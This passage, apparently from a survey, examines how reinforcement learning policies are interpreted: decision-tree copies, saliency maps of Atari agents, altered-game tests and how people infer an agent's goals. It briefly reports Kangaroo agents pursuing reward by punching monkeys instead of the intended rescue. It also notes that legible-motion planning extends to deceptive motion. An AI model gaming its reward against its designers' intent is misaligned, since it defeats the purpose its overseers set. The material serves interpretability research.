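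Learned trees are usually bigger. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) show a CartPole tree with 59 nodes. Its first test is whether the pole's velocity is at most −0.8. They compare it with a "soft" tree, whose first test uses a weighted sum of all four inputs. The soft tree can have fewer tests, but each is harder to understand.

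Short policies can be hard to read too. *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees for Discrete Action Systems* (2020) contains a CartPole policy that fits on one line. With the cart's position x, the pole's angle θ and its angular velocity ω all rescaled to run from 1 to 2, the agent pushes left if

2.39 ≤ x/θ² + 3.50/ω² ≤ 5.06

and right otherwise. According to the accompanying explanation, the condition always holds when the pole is falling left (θ and ω near 1), so the cart goes left. That isn't quite true. With θ and ω at 1 and x at 1.6, the sum is 5.1 and the agent pushes right.

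### Hundreds of steps in a row

A tree shows only how the policy chooses actions, and the environment's response to each action determines which branch applies next. With two possible pushes at each step, there are 1,024 sequences of ten actions and about 10⁶⁰ sequences of 200.

König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, have gone furthest in trying to prove that CartPole trees keep the pole up. Their program splits the set of all possible starting states along the tree's thresholds, calculates where each piece can end up after one step of the action the tree chooses, and repeats. It could not complete a 200-step proof for any of the trees with near-maximal scores, and for one of them the proof reached only step 27. The program slightly overestimates where each piece can end up, so a proof can fail even if the tree would keep the pole up. Still, a high score and a readable tree did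 not establish that the pole stays up.

König and colleagues also retrain each tree from states that lead to the failures. On CartPole, this raised the average number of proven steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7. On a task where a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs ended with a tree that provably gets the car to the top within 200 steps from every permitted start. So proofs about outcomes are possible, at least for tasks with two to four inputs and known physics.

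There is probably no fast way to check the safety of every policy. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that deciding whether one fixed agent is safe can be PSPACE-complete, even given its full description. PSPACE-complete problems need only a moderate amount of memory, but most computer scientists expect them to take impractically long to solve in the worst case. The result therefore doesn't rule out quick safety proofs for particular trees.

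### Programs and logic rules

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, write the policy as a short program instead. A person supplies a sketch that limits the program's form, and a search looks for a program of that form whose outputs are close to a trained network's. They tried this on a car-racing simulator, a task for which the programs can use standard control formulas that compute a correction from the current error, its running total and its rate of change. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe the programs' performance as lower than the network's but satisfactory. The program also steered more smoothly, which is welcome in a car but means it wasn't driving the way the network did.

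A policy can also be rewritten as logic rules. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) extracted such rules from two agents that deliver shelves in a simulated warehouse. The researchers first defined conditions such as "a wanted shelf lies to the north at distance 1". An algorithm then searched for the shortest set of rules that fit the agents' recorded choices. One rule is to move forward when carrying nothing and a wanted shelf is at most one square to the north. Another is to move forward when carrying an unwanted shelf while another agent is somewhere to the west. The second rule is as clear as the first, but its purpose is hard to see.

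At the end of training, the rules produced the action the agent took in almost 30% of cases, up from about 8% at the start. Veronese and colleagues take this as a sign that the rules increasingly match the agents' behaviour. But the share was lower in larger warehouses, and the measure has no penalty for wrong recommendations, so rules that recommended every action in every situation would score 100%. The rules for loading a shelf held up well in the larger warehouses, so they may be usable individually even if the full set describes the agents poorly.

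### How much performance a readable policy gives up

How much score is lost by using a tree instead of a network depends heavily on the task. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves (final actions) and then cut branches away. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, allowed only 16 leaves and trained the trees directly from reward instead of imitating a network. Half-cheetah is a simulated running robot, and Walker2d is a simulated walking robot. Higher scores are better throughout.

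| Task | Size of tree | Tree | Network | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 769 nodes | 21 | 21 | Bastani and colleagues |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 | Bastani and colleagues |
| Half-cheetah | up to 1,024 leaves | 5,023 | 8,898 | Ringer and Tokic |
| Walker2d | up to 1,024 leaves | 1,815 | 3,917 | Ringer and Tokic |
| LunarLander | up to 1,024 leaves | 233 | 149 | Ringer and Tokic |
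| CartPole (500 steps) | up to 16 leaves | 494 | 493 | Vos and Verwer |
| Pendulum | up to 16 leaves | −628 | −149 | Vos and Verwer |

On CartPole, a readable tree performs as well as the network, and Ringer and Tokic cut theirs down to six leaves without losing performance. On the robots, a tree either loses about half the score or grows far too large for anyone to read. The LunarLander result is less impressive than it looks, because the network itself scored well below 200, the score that counts as solving the task.

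Ringer and Tokic measure readability by the number of leaves, and acknowledge that only studies with people could show whether this is a good measure. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) tried to find a better measure without using human participants. They produced about 40,000 copies of trained networks, including trees, linear formulas and very small networks, and rewrote them as plain step-by-step Python. They measured how long each program took to choose an action, as a stand-in for the effort of following one decision, and its length, as a stand-in for the effort of reading the whole program.

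The two measures can disagree. Trees did better than networks on following one decision, since each decision uses only one path, but a small network could do better than a tree on reading the whole policy. The best compromise between score and readability was a tree on Pong and a small network on LunarLander. These are sensible measures, but a computer's running time is weak evidence of whether a person would understand why a threshold is where it is.

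### When the copy differs from the network

Milani and colleagues object that reading a copy explains only the copy. They also warn that the copy learns only from situations that came up while the program was collecting examples, so it may fail in new ones.

The five-square corridor gives an extreme case. Suppose a network has learned to step toward the mark. In the original corridor that always means stepping right, so the fitted tree is just "go right", with no tests. It matches the network's action every time. If the mark moves to square 1 and the agent starts on square 3, the network goes left and the tree goes right. Letting the tree play, as VIPER does, wouldn't reveal this difference, because the tree would also play only in the original corridor.

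A copy can also score about as well as the original policy without behaving like it. Bastani and colleagues describe a long row of squares in which the best policy walks left and steps down through an exit just before the end, for a reward of, say, 33. One copy disagrees with the best policy on only one square, but it misses the exit and gets nothing. Another disagrees almost everywhere, but it walks right and collects slightly less than 33 at the far end. They use the example to argue that a copy should preserve the policy's expected reward, not just agree with its actions, and they're right if the goal is performance. But the better copy ends up at the opposite end of the row, so it would mislead anyone trying to learn where the original was heading.

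How much a mismatch between the tree and the network matters depends on how the tree is used. If engineers replace the network with the tree, whatever they prove about the tree applies to the agent that acts. The losing case in the simplified Pong was a real fault in the tree, and they could find and fix it. If they keep the network and use the tree only to explain it, every claim from the tree is a hypothesis that they still have to test on the network. Trees trained directly from reward avoid this problem because they don't copy a network. For tasks with few inputs, training a tree this way seems the better choice whenever it still scores well.

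### Named inputs and raw pixels

All of these policies depend on inputs that people can already interpret. The Pong network worked from screen images, but the tree received the ball's position and velocity and the movements of the agent's paddle, which a separate program extracted from the images. Bastani and colleagues consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems, since most proofs need a model of the environment in those terms anyway.

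The list of inputs limits what the tree can show about the network. It leaves out the opponent's paddle, for example. If the network's moves depended on that paddle, the tree could only imitate them using the ball and the agent's own paddle, and a reader would conclude that the opponent played no part.

With raw pixels as input, each test would compare one pixel's brightness with a threshold. The test would still be exact, but "pixel 14,207 is brighter than 0.5" means nothing by itself, and the ball could trigger a different branch by moving one pixel to the side. Kohler and colleagues instead gave their policies lists of the objects on screen. With these inputs, a fairly readable policy could solve Pong, which has 20 input numbers, but none of their copies could solve the submarine game Seaquest, which has 180. The number of inputs was also the best predictor of how readable a good policy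 for a task would be.

Another network could turn the pixels into a list of objects, but then people would have to trust that network instead. Researchers who want to understand a pixel-based policy therefore often leave it unchanged and make heat maps of the parts of the image that affect its output, as they have done with the game Breakout.

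## Breakout: testing whether an agent aims at a tunnel

Breakout is an old Atari game in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball in play. The ball knocks bricks out of a wall near the top, and each brick scores points. If the player breaks through the wall at one spot, the ball can get above it and bounce between the ceiling and the top row, clearing many bricks quickly without coming back to the paddle.

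Mnih and colleagues introduced the best-known Breakout agent in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). Strong agents of this kind open such tunnels. According to *TOYBOX* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018), Mnih and colleagues speculated that their agent was learning to do this as a strategy. That interpretation became one of the most famous examples of describing a network's behaviour in human terms.

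### From screen images to joystick moves

The 2015 agent is a deep Q-network, or DQN. Its input is the last four screen images, converted to grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, which makes 28,224 brightness values. Together, the four images show which way the ball is moving. The network outputs one Q value for each joystick action, and the agent takes the action with the largest value. In Breakout, the actions are left, right, fire (to launch the ball) and do nothing.

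The reward contains nothing about tunnels. According to Foley and colleagues, training programs typically give the agent only +1, 0 or −1, depending on whether the score has just gone up, stayed the same or gone down. A tunnel is rewarding because it brings many +1s close together. Training would reinforce whatever moves led to those +1s, whether or not anything in the network corresponds to "tunnel".

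### How to make a saliency map

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, wanted to find out which parts of the screen such agents use. Their agents were actor-critic networks with a memory, which received one grey image of 80 by 80 pixels at a time. The method works like this:

1. Run the network on the current image and note the raw output for each action, before the network converts these numbers into probabilities.
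2. Blur a small round patch of the image.
3. Run the network again, with the same memory, and note the new outputs.
4. Give the patch a score based on how much the outputs changed.
5. Repeat with patches centred every five pixels, and colour the image by score.

In symbols, the altered image is

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

where I is the original image, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is close to 1 at the centre of the patch and fades to 0 around it. With u for the outputs on the original image and u′ for those on the altered one, the score is

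S = ½ Σ (u − u′)²

summed over the actions. If the four outputs change from 2.0, 0.5, 0.1 and 0 to 1.4, 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the score is ½ (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.26. One map of an 80-by-80 image takes 256 extra runs. The critic gets a map of its own, based on the change in its value estimate.

Greydanus and colleagues chose blurring because covering a patch with a grey square adds edges to the image. Blurring the ball mostly makes its position less certain.

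The score doesn't show whether a patch pushes the agent left or right. It can also be high when the agent's choice doesn't change. A blur that raised all four outputs by 1 would score 2 but leave every action's probability the same. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) describes a related problem with DQNs, whose outputs combine the value of the state with the value of each action. If a blur lowers the values of left and right from 5.0 and 5.2 to 2.0 and 2.2, the patch strongly affects how well the agent expects to do but doesn't affect which way it moves.

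Still, the method passed a basic test. Greydanus and colleagues trained some agents on images with extra "hint" pixels that revealed an expert's next move, and others on images where those pixels were random. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but they clearly could from the maps in all three games.

### What the maps showed about tunnelling

The Breakout agent seemed to enter a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. Greydanus and colleagues had expected possible tunnel sites to be bright on the maps from early in a game. In their example, the critic's map is nearly dark at first. Twenty frames later the far left of the wall lights up, and it stays lit for the next 70 frames.

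The bright region that makes it look as if the agent is picking a target was on the critic's map, and the critic only estimates how much reward is coming. The actor's map for the trained agent was mostly bright on the ball and the paddle. A critic should respond to a thinning wall on the left if a lot of reward has usually followed, even if the actor would have sent the ball there anyway.

### Boards with a nearly finished tunnel

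Foley and colleagues tested the behaviour directly. The original Atari games run from closed code, which makes it hard to set up a chosen position, so they wrote their own versions, called ToyBox, in which a researcher can place every brick. They trained two Breakout agents with the same policy-gradient method, one for 10 million steps and one for 50 million. Both played well, averaging 407 and 777 points respectively, out of the 864 available for clearing both levels.

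For each brick in the wall, Foley and colleagues made a board with a tunnel that was complete except for that brick, then timed how long the agents took to knock it out. An agent that aims at tunnels should knock out the last brick quickly wherever the tunnel is. The median time ranged from 17 to 400 steps, depending on the brick. Whatever the board looked like, the agent with less training kept sending the ball to the right side of the screen, and the other kept sending it to the centre column. The team rejected the hypothesis that the agents exploit tunnels in general.

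A habit like this is enough to produce tunnels in an ordinary game. If an agent keeps returning the ball to about the same column, the ball breaks through there first, gets above the wall, and scores many points quickly. Someone watching would see the agent make a tunnel and then benefit from it.

The agents may have been unable to hit some columns. When Foley and colleagues left a single brick on the board, the agents again took anywhere from 20 to 400 steps to remove it, with no obvious pattern, so poor aim probably explains some of the slow times. But the agents coped well with balls launched at angles they may never have met in training, so unfamiliar starts didn't always throw them off. Whatever the causes, "finishes a tunnel wherever one is nearly open" doesn't accurately describe either agent.

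### Mirroring the bricks

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, used ToyBox to test the saliency maps. They took a Breakout frame in which the tunnel was bright on the saliency map and mirrored the brick pattern from left to right. In another version, they mirrored the ball and paddle too. If the tunnel caused the brightness, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel, but it didn't. When they slid the bricks sideways, the tunnel became dimmer on the map as it moved left and brighter as it moved right.

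When Atrey and colleagues mirror the bricks, they change the state of the game, and the game then renders the image. A blur changes only the image, and it produces images that never come up in play, so the network's output for them may mean little.

They conclude that the brightness depended heavily on location. That fits well with the ToyBox agents favouring certain columns. But the experiment alone is weaker evidence about aim, because it measured the maps and not where the ball went. A network has no built-in symmetry between left and right, so its maps could differ greatly for two mirrored tunnels even if it sends the ball to both.

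None of these experiments used the 2015 network. The two ToyBox agents favoured different places despite having the same training settings, so their behaviour is weak evidence about whether the original agent had either habit.

### Forty-six claims and three checks

Atrey and colleagues also searched 90 papers for claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. They found 46 such claims in 11 papers, all about Atari games. In all 46, the bright areas were taken to be what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also included an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further evidence, which in one case was more saliency samples from more games.

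The other two modified the game. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, researchers suspected that an agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet right beside it. The agent went past without eating the pellet.

Some of the claims would be hard to test. One is that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest noticed a diver, mistook it for an enemy and shot at it. Anyone can check whether the agent fired, but it's unclear what would count as evidence that it mistook the diver for an enemy. Another is that a racing agent "celebrates in advance" when the bright area on its map moves from the cars to the mileage counter.

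Three of the claims are about Breakout tunnels. Greydanus and colleagues described a "tunneling mode", and Nikulin and colleagues made the other two claims, each about a different agent. The first agent's map was bright at the end of a finished tunnel, which they took to suggest that the agent saw shooting through the tunnel as a good strategy. They speculated that the second agent had no concept of a tunnel and just struck wherever it had struck before. They ran no experiment to test either explanation. Foley and colleagues found something close to the second explanation in their own agents.

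### The score and the enemies in Amidar

Atrey and colleagues tested two more hypotheses on Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the maps as the player's figure, even though the score has no effect on the game. Perhaps the agent used the score as a clock to look up the next move on a memorised route.

They altered the displayed score in four ways: freezing it, counting it down from 3,000, setting it to random numbers, or periodically resetting it to zero. All four changed how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, so the score did affect its play. But the score's brightness on the maps stayed almost the same as in normal play. Changes in brightness correlated only weakly with changes in reward, between 0.04 and 0.27 for one type of map. The maps correctly indicated that the agent used the score but showed almost nothing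 about how it used it.

The other hypothesis was that enemies get brighter on the maps as they come closer, which would suggest that the agent watches for nearby enemies to dodge them. Atrey and colleagues got this impression from watching the maps. When they measured the relationship over 1,000 frames, it was weak or absent for all five enemies. When they moved enemies nearer and farther by hand, the correlations were within 0.07 of zero.

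### Why one frame cannot show a purpose

A saliency map shows where blurring the image would change the network's output at a single step. A claim that the agent aims at a tunnel is about where the ball goes over hundreds of steps, and where it would go if the wall were different.

Imagine one agent that sends the ball to whichever column has a gap, and another that always sends it to the left. In a game where the gap is on the left, they could make exactly the same moves. The ball and paddle would probably be bright on both agents' maps. The gap could be too, because for either agent it means that reward is on the way. A video of the maps wouldn't help much, since every frame would come from that same game. Huber and colleagues add that an action may depend on a delayed reward that can't be seen in the current image.

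Memory can also make it hard to tell what triggered an agent's action. The Pong agent that Greydanus and colleagues studied won over 95% of its games, often with a shot its opponent couldn't return. As it lined up that shot, the map was bright on the agent's own paddle but almost nowhere else, not even on the ball. They took this as evidence that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves against a predictable opponent, which may be right. But the blur affects only the current image, and the memory still carries information from earlier ones, so the ball could be guiding the paddle even when it is dark on the map. When they shrank the contents of the memory by 1% in a preliminary test, the agent's outputs changed most just before the ball reached the paddle.

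It is also uncertain how closely the maps reflect what a network has learned. Huber and colleagues replaced a DQN's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output, which should change a faithful map a lot. When they randomised the output layer, maps made by the Greydanus method changed less than maps made by simply covering patches of the image. The output layer turns what the network has extracted from the image into a value for each action, so a map that barely depends on it can't explain much about why the network chose one action over another. The underlying difficulty, according to *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026), is that nobody knows a deep network's true reason for a decision, so there is nothing to check the heat map against. To address this, the paper proposes a model of the Atari console whose workings are fully known.

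### Saliency as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues want people to keep using saliency maps, but as a way to come up with hypotheses that they then test by changing the game. They suggest stating each claim in three parts: what is bright on the map, what the agent has supposedly learned, and what behaviour should follow. Greydanus and colleagues found maps useful in this way. They saw that the maps for their weak Ms. Pac-Man agents were dark on the ghosts, so they looked at the reward and found that there was no penalty for being caught.

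The most careful recent defence is *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025). They add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, average this over a fixed set of images, and follow the totals through training. Because the images stay the same, any change must come from the network. They also compare agents trained with different algorithms or rewards, and repeat key results with other kinds of saliency map. To check whether agents whose maps differ also behave differently, they run tests such as changing the colour of the Breakout bricks. This approach involves much less guesswork than looking at a few heat maps. Beylier and colleagues say they include the behavioural tests because the totals can't establish whether the policy uses an object.

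### Pong agents that follow the other paddle

In Pong, a reassuring map was misleading. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents that work from a list of objects and the relations between them, then used VIPER to turn the agents' policies into decision trees. The Pong tree's moves depended largely on the relative vertical positions of the two paddles, and little on the ball.

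This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle up and down after the ball, with a small delay. The two heights have a correlation of more than 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable guide. (The Pong tree from Bastani and colleagues had no input for that paddle.)

Delfosse and colleagues then tested agents that play from pixels. When they made the opponent's paddle invisible but let it keep playing, these agents played no better than random. Yet the saliency maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. The maps correctly showed that the opponent's paddle mattered, but people looking at them assumed that the agent was tracking the ball and watching its opponent.

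A missing paddle is an unusual input, which alone might disrupt a network's play. A second version therefore keeps the opponent's paddle visible but holds it still from the moment the opponent returns the ball until the agent hits it back. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) report in *HackAtari* that agents trained on normal Pong fell from an average of 16.0 to −12.6 in this version. Agents trained on the altered game reached 18.1, so it is playable. The few people who took part scored −13.7 in the normal game and −12.2 in the altered one, so the agents trained on normal Pong still played the altered game about as well as human beginners.

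### Altered and simplified games

The tool *HackAtari* changes Atari games by overwriting parts of the console's memory during play. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) to test six kinds of agent on games they hadn't been trained on. The six were DQN, its variants C51, i-DQN and MDQN, and two agents with an explicit policy, PPO and IMPALA.

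| Agent | Breakout | Breakout, red bricks | Breakout, red paddle and ball | Pong | Pong, opponent holds still |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 123 | 144 | 4 | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 41 | 23 | 2 | 5 | −13 |
| i-DQN | 259 | 103 | 8 | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 284 | 261 | 15 | 20 | −16 |
| PPO | 391 | 413 | 4 | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 303 | 247 | 76 | 9 | 6 |

In Pong, the scores of five of the six agents collapse. IMPALA's two scores are within the margin of error of each other, so following the opponent's paddle isn't inevitable. But IMPALA was already one of the weaker players.

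Most of the agents receive grey images, so they see a new colour as a change in brightness. Making all the bricks red did little harm to DQN, MDQN or PPO. Making the paddle and ball red ruined every agent's score except IMPALA's, which fell by three quarters. This result tells us something about what triggers the agents' moves, but very little about whether they aim at a tunnel, because an agent that keeps missing the ball can't open one.

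Many of the other changes make a game easier. Blüml and colleagues had about 130 people each practise one of 15 games and then play both the original and an altered version. People's scores rose in 13 of the games. IMPALA, the most robust of the agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of them. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, stopping all the cars reduced DQN's score from 27 to 0.

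A score of 0 can be misleading, however. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive joey while monkeys attack her. When the monkeys and their coconuts were removed, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0. Delfosse and colleagues explain, in their work on the Pong trees, that punching monkeys earns more reward in total than reaching the joey, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. The agent was doing what the reward favoured rather than the rescue described in the game's instructions, so its 0 isn't evidence that it forgot how to reach the joey. PPO also seems to have trouble discovering the joey at all, since even the agents trained without monkeys in *HackAtari* scored 0.

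The newest tool, *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), rewrites more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules directly. For example, they can move the ladders in Kangaroo, which *HackAtari* can't do because the console doesn't store the ladders' positions in its memory. In 15 games, PPO agents trained on the normal versions again tended to score lower, this time across a wider range of changes, and they rarely improved. A lower score shows that the policy depended on something the researchers changed, but someone still has to watch the agent play to find out what it is doing instead.

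## What people can tell from watching an agent act

An agent might start at the foot of a T-shaped corridor, with one goal at the west end of the bar and another at the east end. An observer wants to work out which goal the agent is heading for, and knows that the two are equally likely. The observer also knows that on the bar the agent steps toward its goal 90% of the time and away from it 10% of the time.

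Each step changes the odds by Bayes' rule:

odds of east after the step = odds of east before × P(step | east goal) / P(step | west goal)

The agent walks up the stem whichever goal it has, so each step there is equally probable under both goals, and the odds stay at 50:50 however long the stem is. At the junction, the agent steps east. That step has a probability of 0.9 under the east goal and 0.1 under the other, so the odds become 9 to 1, and the observer is 90% sure of the east goal. A second step east makes the odds 81 to 1, or about 99%. If the second step had gone west, the odds would have returned to 50:50.

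The second step adds this much only if the agent's mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that one agent in ten mixes up the goals at the start and then walks steadily to the wrong one. An agent that had stepped east would do so again whether or not it had mixed up the goals, so the observer's confidence would stay at 90%.

The observer also needs to consider the right explanations. Suppose a third possibility is that the agent has no goal and goes east 90% of the time out of habit, and that all three explanations start out equally likely. After one step east, the east goal and the habit are at 47% each and the west goal is at 5%. More steps east will make the west goal even less likely, but the east goal and the habit will stay equally likely. The Breakout agents that kept sending the ball to a favourite column are a real example of such a habit.

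### Why long runs give so little away

In the T, the observer knows where the junction is, but in most tasks the steps that distinguish two goals are scattered among many that serve both. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives the example of a head chef who sends a cook for two raw eggs, which could be for a frittata or a soufflé.

The reward often comes too late to help an observer understand a particular action. In chess, for example, it follows the last move. Knowing which features influenced an action doesn't solve this, because, as Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, those features don't show how the action contributes to the agent's long-term objective.

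In *EDGE*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) look for the moves that decided a game's result. Their program uses finished games to fit a model that predicts the final score from the sequence of states and actions, then reads off how much weight the model gives each step. It doesn't need access to the agent's network. This can help an engineer find where a lost game went wrong. But the agent may not have chosen a decisive step for its effect, as when a clumsy return happens to wrong-foot the opponent.

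People watching an agent can also mistake a means for an end. A cook boils water to make pasta, but a viewer who leaves early sees only someone boiling water. *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (Mi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more surprising case with simulated predators and prey. A prey agent loses 1 point when a predator catches it and small amounts for accelerating and turning. Its reward doesn't depend on how close it is to other prey. Yet after training in an open field, the prey turned to face the same way and drew together, and most people watching would probably say they were trying to form a herd.

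Mi and colleagues investigated what each animal was responding to by placing a virtual prey, invisible to the others, at every point on the map and recording which way the policy turned it. The real prey were converging on the lines where the two nearest predators were equally far away. So the herd seems to form because many prey head for the same safe strip. In a version without predators, the prey still faced the same way but didn't draw closer together, which fits this explanation.

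The large number of possible runs adds to these difficulties, because a recording shows only one of them. With A actions available at each step, there are Aᵀ possible sequences of T steps. A small version of Pac-Man with 5 actions has 390,625 possible sequences of eight steps. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2023) notes that most of these lead to the same few positions, because Pac-Man and the ghost go back and forth. The number of distinct situations grows as if there were only 2 or 3 actions per step, so eight steps lead to between 256 and 6,561 of them. By contrast, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) quotes an estimate of about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step of the strategy game StarCraft II.

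### How people infer goals from movement

People are nevertheless quick to see goals in movement. Baker and colleagues explain this as inverse planning. The observer has a rough idea of how a sensible agent would pursue each goal, and works backwards from the movement to the goal:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The first factor on the right comes from a model of planning. In the mazes, an agent can stay put or step in any of eight directions. A straight step carries a penalty of 1, a diagonal step √2, and standing still 1 until the agent reaches its goal. An agent in the model usually takes the route with the lowest total penalty but sometimes errs, like the one in the T. Walking to a gap in a wall adds needless penalty unless the goal lies behind the wall, so it is evidence that the goal is there.

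The second factor is what the observer expects beforehand, which matters a lot. Baker and colleagues describe a woman walking down the street who stops and runs back the way she came. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. An observer who doesn't consider that goals can change or that a trip can have stages can't reach either explanation.

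They therefore had people watch animated agents move through mazes, and compared the viewers' judgements with several versions of the model, including one that allows changing goals and one that allows subgoals. In one experiment people judged the agent's goal while it was still moving, in another they judged it in retrospect, and in a third they predicted what the agent would do next. People's answers were close to those of an approximately rational observer, and what they counted as a possible goal depended on the situation.

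These experiments are good evidence of how people judge, but they don't show that the judgements would be correct for a trained network. They compared people with a model of inference, not with the inner workings of an unfamiliar machine. The inference works only if the agent chooses its actions roughly as a sensible planner would. That is usually a fair assumption about another person, but a poor one about a policy like the Q table from the five-square corridor, which does no planning.

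Knowing this may not help much. Baker and colleagues cite earlier research in which simple moving shapes gave adults a strong impression of mental states, even after the experimenters had told them not to interpret the shapes that way. Babies of six to twelve months already expect a moving shape to take an efficient path to its goal. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*

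A 2018 paper describes a Pac-Man agent that has no knowledge of the rules and has only learned to maximise its reward. Its moves often match what a person would do, so people can assume it has a person's reasons. They notice that something is wrong only when it makes a strange move.

### Predictable and legible movement

Designers can make a robot's goal easier to infer. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish two properties that are easy to confuse. Motion is predictable if someone who already knows the goal would expect it, and legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can work it out from the motion.

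Suppose two cups stand side by side and a robot arm reaches for the right-hand one. A straight reach is predictable because it is the shortest path, but for the first half of it, an observer can't tell which cup the hand is going to. A reach that swings out to the right is longer and would puzzle someone who knew the goal, but it lets an observer rule out the left-hand cup almost at once. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that moving predictably can conflict with revealing the goal early.

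Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, had novices judge a robot's motion and found that moderate exaggeration made the robot's goal clearer. Beyond a certain point, exaggeration confused the novices and made them much less confident that they knew what the robot was going to do.

Legible behaviour sometimes takes no extra steps. Suppose the stem of the T is two squares wide and the agent starts in the west column. To reach the east goal, it has to cross to the east column at some point, and crossing at the bottom takes no more steps than crossing at the top. Crossing at the first step gives an observer strong evidence of the agent's goal, but ordinary training doesn't favour it because both routes give the same return. Designers who want legible behaviour therefore generally have to specify it. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) also extends the mathematics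 to deception, since a robot that can calculate which motion reveals its goal can also calculate which motion suggests a different one.

### Predicting an agent's next target

Anderson and colleagues tested whether explanations help people understand a learned policy. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, a tank had to attack one of four objects on the map. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends.

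The researchers divided the participants into four groups. A control group saw only the game and the score. Another group also saw saliency maps, and a third saw bar charts that split the expected reward of each action into six types, such as "enemy fort destroyed". The last group saw both. Participants predicted each target before they saw the agent's choice and any explanation, so an explanation could only help with later predictions.

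At the end, the participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of correct points. People who had seen both the reward charts and the saliency maps scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005; a gap at least this large would come up about once in 200 such studies if the explanations made no difference). People who had seen only one of the two did not score significantly higher than the control group. When the researchers pooled the groups, the evidence of a benefit was stronger for the reward charts (p = 0.012) than for the saliency maps (p = 0.086).

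The charts also showed that the trained agent's value estimates included penalties for future attacks on friends, although it never seemed to attack a friend if it had another option. During training the agent sometimes acted at random and hit its friends, and its estimates still included the resulting penalties after the random actions had stopped. The agent's moves hardly showed this. Only eight participants noticed it, and all eight had seen the reward charts.

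The predictions were much less encouraging. None of the groups improved over the 14 decisions, and accuracy depended mostly on the situation:

- At four of the points, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly without any explanation.
- At two points, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. Every group did no better than the 25% expected from guessing.
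- At another point, 77% of all participants were wrong. Many expected the agent to attack an enemy tank, either because it was weak or because it threatened a friend, but the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere.
- At three points, the control group did best and the group with both explanations did worst.

One member of the control group correctly predicted an attack at one of those last three points "because it is the lowest health of all of the enemy objects". The designers expected the agent to prefer large, healthy targets in general, so this person may well have been right for the wrong reason. People with both explanations tried to take everything into account, and they ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), the longer account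 of the experiment, reports that people who saw the reward charts found the task more mentally demanding than those who saw only saliency maps.

The game was deliberately small, and 14 decisions may be too few to learn an agent's habits, so the lack of improvement might not hold if people watched the agent for longer. Still, saliency maps also helped little in the Pac-Man experiment in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, where people predicted the agent's moves equally well from maps and from plain screenshots.

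### Choosing which moments to show

Anderson's participants saw every decision, but when an agent makes thousands, someone has to choose a few to show. HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir published in 2018, builds a short summary from the states where the choice of action matters most. A common measure of a state's importance is the gap between the highest and lowest Q values among its actions.

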